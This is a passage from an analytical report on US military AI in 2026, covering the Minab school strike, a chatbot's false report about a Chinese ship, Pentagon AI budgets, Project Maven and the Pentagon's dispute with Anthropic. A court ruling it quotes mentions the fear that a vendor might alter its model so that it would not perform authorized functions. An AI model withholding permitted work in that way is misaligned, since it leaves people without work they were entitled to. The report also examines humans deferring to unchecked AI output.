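According to Military Times, US lawmakers asked the Pentagon a narrower question about the school: "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" Even a yes would not explain how the person verified it. They may have checked the coordinates against the old record and found a match, looked at a recent image for a few seconds, or had the right image and deferred to Maven.

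### Blaming the AI and blaming people

Some people object to the phrase "AI error" because it excuses the people involved. At Minab, people left the record uncorrected, and people reportedly chose to ignore the warnings. In the ship case, a person asked the chatbot, accepted its answer and sent the result to others. Schuler notes that the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI make personnel responsible for exercising appropriate judgment about its use. If officials can blame the AI, they can respond by buying a newer model without anyone having to explain why the checks failed.

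According to ynet, CNN drew a similar lesson from the ship. It saw the immediate danger in that case as people making momentous decisions based on false information produced by AI, rather than AI escaping human control. One of CNN's sources said that AI lets people reach a bad idea faster.

The opposite objection is that blaming "human error" excuses the system those people were given. Analysts quoted in Futurism's *Moral Hazard* warn that such failures can happen even with humans in the loop, because commanders and operators "may become too willing to defer to algorithmic recommendations". Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, also told Albergotti there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". If the military can predict this behavior, blaming the last person who approved a target ignores the responsibility of whoever chose the software, set the pace and decided how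 many reviewers to employ.

The ship case partly supports this second objection. US officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post. CNN also found no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. Another of its sources, quoted by Brittiney V, said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces. Analysts should know not to circulate unchecked chatbot answers, but an organization that gives them chatbots without a common rule for checking the output should expect some of them to do so anyway.

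These objections conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people. The objection to "AI error" applies best to senior commanders, if they really did see warnings and go ahead, and the objection to "human error" applies best to junior staff who had to work with tools, data and deadlines that others had chosen. For Minab, "human error" accurately describes the source of the false record but doesn't explain why it led to a strike in 2026. For the ship, "AI error" explains the nuclear components but not the armed personnel preparing to board.

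Albergotti compares the reaction to Minab with public attitudes to self-driving cars, which have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers but can lose public support after a single crash. General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise, had to end its robotaxi service in San Francisco after one accident. The comparison is useful, but it depends on accident rates. Applying it to targeting would require knowing how often strikes go wrong with and without AI, and the Pentagon has not published those figures for Iran.

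Albergotti also recognizes that the comparison has a problem because automation increases the number of strikes a military can carry out. The total number of mistakes can rise even if each strike is less likely to be a mistake. Software that draws on thousands of records without checking their age can make the same mistake as an analyst who relies on one outdated record, but across a whole target list instead of at one building.

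## What the Pentagon is spending on AI, and what it buys

In April 2026, seven weeks after the strike on Minab, the Pentagon asked Congress for a very large increase in funding for AI and drones. By August, the spending bills in Congress had left out most of it. News reports often mention only the request because they mix different kinds of budget figures.

A budget request is what the president asks Congress for. The yearly defense policy law, the NDAA, authorizes programs, but the military cannot spend anything until Congress passes an appropriation, the law that provides the money. A contract ceiling is the most the Pentagon can order from a company under one contract, and it may end up ordering much less. In May 2025, for example, the Pentagon added $795 million to Palantir's contract for Maven, which raised the ceiling to almost $1.3 billion through 2029. That figure does not show how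 much the Pentagon has paid Palantir.

Most of the 2027 request goes through the usual yearly appropriations. The remaining $350 billion, which budget documents call "mandatory" funding, depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Congress first used reconciliation for defense appropriations in 2025, according to Defense One.

### What the 2027 request contains

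President Trump announced the $1.5 trillion total on January 7, before the war. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) puts the department's share at $1.45 trillion. The rest is probably for defense work at other agencies, such as the Energy Department's nuclear weapons programs. The department's request is 44 percent higher than the comparable fiscal 2026 figure of $1.009 trillion.

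| Part of the 2027 request | Amount | What it covers | Share that needs reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, and links between the services' command systems | $58.5 billion | Computing centers ($46.0 billion), AI in existing systems ($6.8 billion), Maven and a related strike-coordination network ($2.3 billion), research ($2.2 billion) | At least $46.0 billion |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0 billion | Drones for air, land and sea, with their logistics, software and training | $39.2 billion |
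| Defenses against drones | $20.6 billion | Interceptors and defenses for bases | $14.4 billion |

The first row is about 4 percent of the department's request. The three rows total about 9 percent, if the Pentagon has not counted anything twice.

Nearly four-fifths of the "AI" money is for computing centers. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) says the military buys its AI chips in scattered, disconnected clusters, and proposes government-owned infrastructure instead. Stanley told Congress that the largest sites would use more than 100 megawatts and train models on classified data. Regional centers would adapt those models to a particular area, and portable units on trucks or ships would analyze drone footage.

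The press has reported three different figures for this plan. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* covers only the procurement budget line. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* covers supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them. The full request is $46 billion, and the smaller figures are probably parts of it.

The drone money is also less about AI than it sounds. The Pentagon's main drone initiative, Drone Dominance, would receive $53.6 billion:

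- $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems
- $14.4 billion for defenses against other people's drones, at more than 250 sites
- $13.5 billion for a logistics network, including leased sites and thousands of container platforms
- $4.5 billion for the software and interfaces that let autonomous systems work together
- $4.3 billion for personnel, exercises and sustainment

Only the $4.5 billion is clearly for autonomy. Some of the drones will have AI on board, but the total also includes drones that soldiers fly by remote control.

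Even the Pentagon's own documents are inconsistent about what some of the money is for. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), a set of slides, lists $20.6 billion for "other" drone programs outside Drone Dominance, while the overview book lists the same amount for all counter-drone work. The second reading fits better because it produces a total of $74.6 billion for drones and counter-drone technology, which would explain the $75 billion in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

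### How much the money has grown

Parts of the 2027 request are easier to compare with 2026 than the whole. ExecutiveGov reports that the total for drones and counter-drone systems is three times the 2026 level, which implies about $25 billion in 2026. The procurement line for AI infrastructure had no money in 2025 or 2026. The biggest increase is at the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office that tests drones and other autonomous systems with special operations forces. It had $225.9 million in 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. These are the fastest-growing lines, so military AI spending as a whole is growing more slowly.

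These figures are also requests. *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that none of the congressional spending bills included the $350 billion in reconciliation money, and lists the Autonomous Warfare Group among the biggest losers. The House Appropriations Committee gave the group $1 billion, which is more than four times its 2026 budget but less than 2 percent of the request.

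Without reconciliation, the AI row in the table would shrink from $58.5 billion to at most $12.5 billion, and the two drone rows from $74.6 billion to about $21 billion, slightly less than the 2026 level implied by ExecutiveGov. So whether drone spending triples or stays roughly flat depends mostly on the reconciliation bill, which Congress had not passed when these analyses appeared. Senator Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, called funding so many priorities this way a "terrible risk."

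The $2.3 billion for Maven and the strike-coordination network is probably safer. It does not appear in the technology section of the mandatory request, so it seems to depend on the regular budget.

Usage is better evidence of growth than the budget. Stanley said in May that Maven had more than 50,000 users and that the department had seen a fourfold increase in users during the Iran campaign. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that more than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, by May. Officials also told Lee that the Army had sent nearly 10,000 AI-powered drones to the Middle East since the war began.

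High user counts can include many people who use the tools only lightly. In September one official told DefenseScoop that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official also said GenAI.mil did not allow users to build agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, though Stanley had told Congress in May that the platform had already deployed more than 60,000 of them. Access may vary by office.

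### Maven becomes permanent

Reuters reported in March, after the strike on Minab, that the Pentagon was making Maven a program of record. An experimental project can end when its sponsors leave, but officials have to defend a program of record in every year's budget, which gives Congress a specific item to question or cut.

Stanley sounded somewhat ambivalent about the change in his testimony. He praised the original Project Maven for breaking with programs of record, which he said often delivered tools that were already obsolete. But he also presented Maven's new status as part of a plan to spread AI across the force, and said the department would consider centralizing its work on linking the services' command systems at the same time.

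On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to use their AI on classified systems: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic was not among them. The stated aims included helping troops make decisions in "complex operational environments".

### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). A figure like this is usually a maximum. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

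In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, says he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26, two days before the war. It said the compromise wording would have let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will".

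Hegseth formally determined on March 3 that Claude was a supply chain risk, a label that normally applies to foreign adversaries and shuts a company out of Pentagon work. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. By then the war had started, and Central Command was using Claude through Maven to run part of the campaign.

Neither of Anthropic's prohibitions would obviously have applied to the two errors. A person approved the strikes in Iran, so Maven was not acting as an autonomous weapon, and the report on the Chinese ship involved foreign cargo. The dispute was about who decides how the military may use a model, and had little to do with how often the model is wrong.

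The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, and courts have disagreed about them. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one supply chain risk designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude, but bars it from punishing Anthropic by telling contractors to cut unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

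On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform authorized national security functions (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

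Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that Maven had switched months earlier, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The Korean news story *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites an October 5 BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had missed its original end-of-August target because Claude was built into so many systems.

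Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Neither comparison shows whether the replacements make fewer false statements.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30 Hegseth announced a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring the military's scattered drone programs together. It would be the 12th combatant command, on the same level as Central Command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). In October, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service will also set up its own component.

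Under an internal memo of November 30, the command should begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The planners were to give the services instructions on robotics careers by December 4. They should consult Congress about the command's powers by December 31 and send Trump a nominee for commander by January 7.

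Congress must authorize a new combatant command of this kind. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That suggests the Pentagon intends to start much of the work anyway, although delegated powers would probably be more limited than those a new law could provide.

The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. Maven is used for a different activity, finding and ranking targets, though the two are starting to overlap. Stanley's office supports the Autonomous Warfare Group by using AI to find enemy equipment in footage and coordinate large drone swarms.

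### Whether the errors changed anything

The strike on Minab took place on February 28. Reports on the Chinese ship and on Maven's recommendation of the school appeared on September 18 and 19. The main decisions around those dates are listed below.

| Period | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Before February 28 | Trump's $1.5 trillion total; the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 12; the "any lawful use" order; the failed talks with Anthropic |
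| February 28 to September 17 | The formal designation of Anthropic and the removal order; Maven as a program of record; the detailed 2027 request; agreements with seven AI companies; Maven's switch to other models |
| After the September reports | The Autonomous Warfare Command and its timetable; an AI pilot program for handling classified information; the end of the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's products |

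The Pentagon had chosen its direction before the war, and budget requests take months to prepare, so the April documents are a poor test of how it responded to a strike in late February. The decisions made after September are a better test, because by then officials had known about both errors for months.

None of the reporting on these decisions attributes a change or a delay to either error. The main exception is Maven, where the Pentagon and Palantir made dozens of software changes after the strike, some meant to catch old intelligence. The budget line for Maven gives no separate amount for that work. The delays had other causes. The military took longer than planned to remove Claude because it was so widely used, and the drone and computing money stalled over the use of reconciliation.

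Officials have cited the war as a reason to buy more AI. Stanley told Congress that the campaign was "proving the power and scope" of AI-enabled warfare, and that the remaining question was how to extend it to more than three million users. In his written statement, he mentioned the 13,000 targets but not the school strike. Two weeks earlier, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had raised the strike with Hegseth and complained that he had not promised to keep AI from making final targeting decisions.

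The mistake Michael admitted to in September was that the Pentagon had relied on a single AI model. He worried that the Pentagon would fall behind when another company took the lead.

The new command's planners came closer to acknowledging the risk of error when they wrote in an open letter in October that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Their plan measures success by how quickly a battlefield problem gets a working solution that the military can scale up.

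The AI pilot program for classified information, which the Pentagon announced on October 7, has a similar emphasis. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the program's founding memo blames outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission. The announcement came less than three weeks after CNN's story about the Chinese ship, in which the chatbot had also handled classified intelligence.

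The 2027 request includes a $500 million item for fast-moving AI projects, among them "AI-enabled intelligence reporting", the kind of work that went wrong in that case. The Pentagon wrote the request in April, before the public knew about the ship. Better tools might well include the source checks that the analyst's chatbot lacked, but staff are adopting AI faster than any common rule for checking it. A week before the ship story broke, an official told Vincent that staff had to run a product through AI at least once before bringing it into the office.

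## The military case for more AI, premise by premise

The officials behind this expansion argue that a slower military would be in greater danger, without claiming that AI is free of mistakes. Hegseth presented the policy in January, in a speech covered by DefenseScoop's *'Accelerate like hell'* (2026) and in an AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026). In the memo he called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and told the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend.

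Officials could then cite results from the war with Iran. Cooper said in March that AI helped American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). Stanley told Congress on May 14 that in Iraq and Afghanistan "scaling operations meant scaling people", but that AI had changed this.

The strongest case for more military AI rests on five claims. American sensors collect far more than analysts can look at, so a force without AI wastes intelligence it already has. A force with AI can find threats and hit them before they move or fire, which protects its own troops. China is working on the same tools, and the US could not wait until a war with China to start building them. AI can also weigh more evidence about each target than a tired analyst can, so strikes should become more accurate.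 And if a strike goes wrong because somebody missed a piece of information, better software could find that information next time.

None of this is silly, but the evidence is much better for some of these premises than for others.

### The side that decides faster wins

The argument from speed usually relies on the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Lyngaas explains that John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, coined the term for the cycle that commanders repeat throughout a battle.

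If a missile launcher drives out of a tunnel, a drone films it (observe), analysts work out what it is and what is near it (orient), a commander decides whether to attack (decide), and an aircraft fires (act). The cycle then starts again with new footage. If the launcher's crew needs ten minutes to fire and drive away, a fifteen-minute American cycle ends with a bomb landing on an empty road, while a five-minute cycle hits the launcher before it fires. The slower side also falls further behind over time, because it keeps responding to a situation that has already changed.

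Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that criticizes the Pentagon's approach and wants Congress to require a human role in lethal decisions, agrees that the side with the faster decision loop has a structural advantage.

The war produced at least one good example of AI's speed being useful. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, cites Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, as saying that AI had cut the time it took to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Speed is clearly worth having here, because a late warning about a missile is useless to a pilot and a false warning often leads only to a detour.

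Broader results are harder to credit to AI. General Caine said on March 10 that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent since the start of the war and ballistic missile attacks by 90 percent. Thousands of bombs could have had that effect without AI, and Iran may have been saving its missiles.

But the loop helps only if the orienting is right. ARI warns that people supervise worst at high speed and volume, when errors also spread faster than anyone can catch them.

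Speed was of little use at Minab, because the building had stood in the same place for more than a decade. More than two-thirds of the campaign's targets were not dynamic, so planners presumably knew about them in advance. Some fixed targets are urgent on the first day, because radars start working and headquarters empty out once the bombs fall, but it is hard to believe that this was true of every building on a list of 1,000.

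A better reply is that if Maven produces a draft list in minutes instead of hours, staff could spend the time saved on verification. The technology allows this, but the Pentagon's performance measures discourage it. Hegseth's memo orders officials to measure deployment speed, operational cycle time, use of the tools and effect on the mission, but it does not order anyone to count mistaken strikes.

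The Navy's AI strategy, released in July, after Minab, has the same bias. The Navy promises "faster, better decisions", but the key metric is "Mean Time to Effect", the time between capturing new data and producing a military response or adaptation, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. A unit that used its spare hours to recheck old targets would score worse on this metric.

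Hegseth's slogan also mixes up two kinds of speed. The OODA loop is about decisions in battle, while much of the memo is about buying and installing software. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. A faster loop may well win a fight, but that doesn't mean the military has to install a model in 30 days rather than 90.

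Jake Steckler, a US Army veteran at the AI policy research group GovAI, told TechCrunch after the ship story that putting speed of adoption above everything else would probably cause incidents, which would make troops lose trust in the tools and slow adoption. He still thinks the tools can be useful with the right safeguards.

### More targets with fewer people

This premise has the best evidence of the five. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol that his staff often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts to process it. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Lee that the department collects more data than it has "trained eyeballs" to look at.

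In a sworn declaration that Schogol confirmed as authentic, Stanley said the military used AI in Iran to "deploy over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that strikes of that speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. His claim may be a little strong, since American planners had spent decades listing Iranian targets before Maven existed.

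The savings could extend beyond targeting. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose researchers claimed that Maven let 20 people do the work of 2,000, also looked at resupplying artillery units with ammunition and at planning daily air missions, which now takes 72 hours. It concluded that similar software could do both jobs faster and with fewer people.

The claim about "fewer people" needs a qualification. General Kurilla has said that the pace of operations in Afghanistan depended on how much data the military could gather and analyze. Lyngaas adds that the need for people to review and approve targets grew with the data. AI does much of the searching, but people still have to review the results, so if a command cuts staff while its target lists grow, each reviewer has more targets to check.

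The time available to review each target is difficult to estimate because the officials who cite the strike totals do not give the number of reviewers. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) divides 24 hours by roughly 500 targets and gets just under three minutes for each, but this assumes that the command reviews its targets one at a time. Fifty teams working in parallel would have nearly two and a half hours per target.

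Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment has a more basic objection. He told O'Connor that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". In his account, systems like Maven produce as many potential military targets as possible but do not address whether hitting them would serve any strategic purpose.

The course of the war supports him. On March 11 Trump reportedly told Axios that there was "practically nothing left to target". Over the next four weeks US forces hit more than 7,000 further targets. In July, after the April ceasefire failed to end the conflict, Cooper reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade.

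A shortage of missiles may constrain the US more than a shortage of targets, which evidently wasn't what kept it from winning. Britské listy's *Válka v Íránu stála USA už 38 miliard dolarů* (2026) describes a September budget report that put the cost of the war at $38 billion or more and estimated that rebuilding missile stocks could take five years. For a force that is running out of missiles, software that finds more targets is not much use, though software that ranks them well becomes more valuable.

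Officials can answer that Feldstein is blaming the software for the results of a strategy. According to the Washington Institute, Cooper said the military had met its objectives in under 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region. On this view, commanders did what politicians asked of them, and the rest was up to the politicians. This is a fair defense of the software, but it is less convincing as a defense of the result, because Iran can still threaten the region by closing the strait to most shipping.

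AI very probably lets a smaller staff strike more targets. Some officials also present the number of targets as proof that AI-enabled warfare works, which is a separate claim.

### Rivals will field it anyway

Hegseth told senators in April that "we absolutely have to stay ahead," Lee reported. China is the rival that officials worry about most. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said AI would provide key advantages in a future war with China, according to The Washington Times (2025).

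The most detailed public evidence is in *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), another CSET study. The researchers collected more than 9,000 requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, in which China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) invited companies to bid for AI-related work. They used a language model to help sort and translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves.

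The PLA was asking for much of what the Pentagon already has. One request was for a system that would automatically connect intelligence from different sources by target location, and another was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests concerned finding American ships and submarines. The PLA has an extra motive because it sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

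This is strong evidence that China wants military AI, but much weaker evidence that it has fielded any. Many of the contracts were small, most were due within three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of experiments and prototypes. However, the study covered only public documents, so it probably omits the PLA's most advanced work.

Stanley made China's effort sound larger by comparing only government spending. He told Congress that the Chinese state had invested $150 billion to $300 billion in energy and computing for AI over recent decades, against tens of billions in coordinated federal spending. But earlier in the same statement he said that private companies had spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Leaving that out of the comparison is odd, because the Pentagon's strategy is to draw on this private investment.

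If China does field these systems soon, the US would need to respond, but not necessarily by building faster versions of them. Probasco and colleagues recommend spending on deception and on ways to blind or survive Chinese sensors. They also want the US to experiment faster, which is close to Hegseth's position, though they pair it with responsible adoption. They suggest talking to Beijing about minimum technical standards, even though binding commitments are unlikely.

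China's defense ministry has said that giving algorithms power over life and death risks a "technological runaway", according to the news site see.mv. The statement doesn't bind the PLA, which is trying to buy targeting software, but it gives diplomats a basis for talks.

The case also depends on how close the race is. Allen told Lee that the US currently has an edge in military AI performance. *An AI Military Gap Opens Between the U.S. and Everyone Else* makes a stronger claim, as its title suggests. A country that is ahead can give up some of its lead to allow time for testing.

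The official reply is that careless rivals can catch up quickly. Allen said Russia introduces AI faster because it worries much less about killing civilians or its own troops. Coffman, the retired general, told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran all aim to replace human decision-makers and that the US does not. If he is right, American caution puts the US at a disadvantage. But untested weapons are less reliable, and there is little public evidence on whether skipping tests helps militaries fight better.

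The incident with the Chinese ship further complicates this premise. Officials want AI partly to prepare for a conflict with China, but in the spring an unchecked AI answer nearly started a confrontation that neither side had any reason to want. If China's officer corps uses AI to compensate for its own weaknesses, it could easily make the same mistake about American forces.

### AI makes strikes more accurate

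Stanley told Congress that AI can sift through data "faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone". Cooper listed "precision" among the campaign's strengths, and officials have called it the "most precise" air campaign in history, a claim Arquilla disputes.

Stanley was talking about software that reads data correctly, while "precise" bombing usually means that the weapon lands where somebody aimed it. Neither kind of accuracy guarantees that the building is a lawful target. At Minab, the missiles seem to have hit the building they were meant to hit, so the strike was precise in that sense, but it still killed more than 100 children.

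Even software that recognizes objects well in one setting can do worse in another. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly in Russia or Germany because the landscape is different. It would give wrong answers with the same confidence as right ones.

Some of what the Pentagon is buying may trade accuracy for lower cost. Allen told Lee that a drone that uses AI to steer by pictures of the ground is "probably less reliable" than a Tomahawk, but costs a fraction as much. That trade can make sense for a military short of missiles, but it undercuts the general claim that AI makes strikes more accurate.

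Even if AI does reduce the error rate, the number of wrong targets can rise, because it equals the error rate multiplied by the number of strikes. If one strike in 1,000 hit something it should not have (an invented rate, for illustration), a campaign of 13,000 strikes would hit 13 wrong targets. If better AI then halved the error rate to one in 2,000 but also let the military carry out four times as many strikes, the next campaign would have 52,000 strikes and hit 26 wrong targets.

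Halving the error rate reduces the total number of errors only if the number of strikes less than doubles. Officials promise to increase speed and scale by much more than that.

A defender of the Pentagon would say that this leaves out what the extra strikes achieve. Destroying a missile launcher may save the people it would have killed, and a more intense war may end sooner. Mistakes also happen without AI. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and that investigators blamed human error. These are good arguments, but settling them requires the real error rates with and without AI, and the Pentagon has published neither for the strikes on Iran.

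Counts of damaged buildings don't show how many targeting errors the U.S. made. In April, Senator Gillibrand cited press reports that 22 schools had been hit, and Arquilla mentions nearly two dozen schools and 10 hospitals in addition to Minab. Some of those buildings may have been next to a military target, and Israel may have hit others.

Measuring the error rate properly would take a lot of work. If one strike in 1,000 is a mistake, more than a third of random samples of 1,000 strikes would contain no mistakes. Even if complete audits of two campaigns this size found 13 mistakes in the first and 6 in the second, the difference could still be due to luck. Larry Lewis told O'Connor that a military that does not assess the effects of its AI operations cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse. Such an assessment would start with investigating strikes afterward, but Cohen's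 sources said in July that commanders had not ordered the standard intelligence review even for Minab.

Testing before a war could provide some of the missing evidence, but Hegseth regards much of it as an obstacle. In January he said that barriers in areas including "test and evaluation" now count as operational risks and that "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Experts have warned that the Pentagon lacks the workforce and testing infrastructure to verify its AI systems independently, according to a summary by the Royal Australian Air Force.

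In October the Government Accountability Office found that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The projects it surveyed included weapons for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

Outsiders have also lost an easy way to check the accuracy claim. In late July the Pentagon removed the web pages that led to about 25 years of annual reports from its independent weapons-testing office, though some of the documents stayed online at their direct addresses. První zprávy's *Když Pentagon skrývá testy zbraní, problém není jen utajení* (2026) gives the Pentagon's reason: adversaries could use AI to piece together weaknesses from unclassified reports. That worry is reasonable, but the removal means the public has to take more of the claim on trust.

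### Errors call for more AI

The last premise is that the critics' main example, the strike on the school, supports using more AI. If an old record caused the strike, the military needs software that finds old records. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope a program could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. Clues were available, and UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* notes that the school even had its own website. A program can check thousands of dull old entries every night, which no team of analysts will do.

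For this to have saved the school, however, several things would have to be true.

| What would have to be true | What the reporting suggests |
|---|---|
| The software could reach evidence of the school | Yes for the public web and satellite images; no for the analyst's 2019 note, which sat in an unconnected tool |
| Somebody had told the software to look for such evidence | Apparently not; Maven gained this kind of check after the strike |
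| The warning was specific | The reported warnings concerned old intelligence in general, and did not identify a school |
| Somebody with authority acted on it | Senior commanders reportedly went ahead despite the warnings |
| The correction reached the official database | Maven still cannot make that correction on its own |

The first two conditions are technical, and the military could meet them. The fourth matters most, because if commanders passed over the earlier warnings, it isn't clear that another would have changed the outcome.

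The best reply is that a specific warning is much harder to ignore than a vague one. A warning that a record is old might apply to half the list, while a warning that a building has a playground and a school website would apply to very few targets. If, for example, a check flagged 50 of 1,000 targets and each took an analyst two hours to resolve, a dozen analysts could finish in a little over eight hours. If it flagged 500, they would need more than 80 hours each, and a commander about to start a war would be tempted to skip the reviews. The software's false-alarm rate therefore matters a great deal, and the Pentagon has not published that figure either.

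Much of the proposed remedy isn't AI. It includes connecting two databases, which is ordinary engineering, and a replacement for the 1980s target database that is years late. CSET found in its case studies that the main obstacle was getting access to data, much of it in slides and spreadsheets held by individual units, and that writing the software was easier.

Hegseth's memo addresses this problem. It gave the services and commands 30 days to hand over catalogs of their data, set the same deadline for intelligence data, and required anyone who refuses a data request from Stanley's office to justify the refusal within seven days. Those orders may do more to prevent another Minab than a newer model would. But the 30 days ran out in early February, and the school was still listed as a military site in the target database on February 28. After a database is cataloged, someone still has to connect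 it and correct its contents.

That takes people, and the military may not have enough of them. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism, and that he could already barely find people for the work in 2017, according to The Decoder. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

In Lewis's experience, harm to civilians often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and he told O'Connor that AI that only copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error". The changes to Maven after the strike suggest that the military has started to ask for tools that flag such assumptions. Whether the tools work depends on how commanders respond to these warnings at the start of a war.

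The ship case gives this premise less support, because a second use of AI only made the false answer look more official. A checking program might have caught the mistake if it had compared the chatbot's answer with the cargo manifest, but one that read only the finished report would have found nothing wrong.

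## Whether human approval amounts to human control

Officials answer most worries about AI in targeting by saying that a person makes the final decision. Admiral Cooper said so in March. Rep. Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, went further, saying "There's never a situation where a human's not in the loop" when the military decides to use a weapon, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. In the same article, the committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, said Congress did not have enough detail to know whether a person always approves strikes. He wasn't seeking that detail either, saying "My plate is full already."

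Witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16 said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was very probably the hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission described in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a bipartisan House body that can hold hearings but cannot advance legislation.

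Five witnesses submitted written testimony to the commission: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None of them represented the Pentagon or Palantir.

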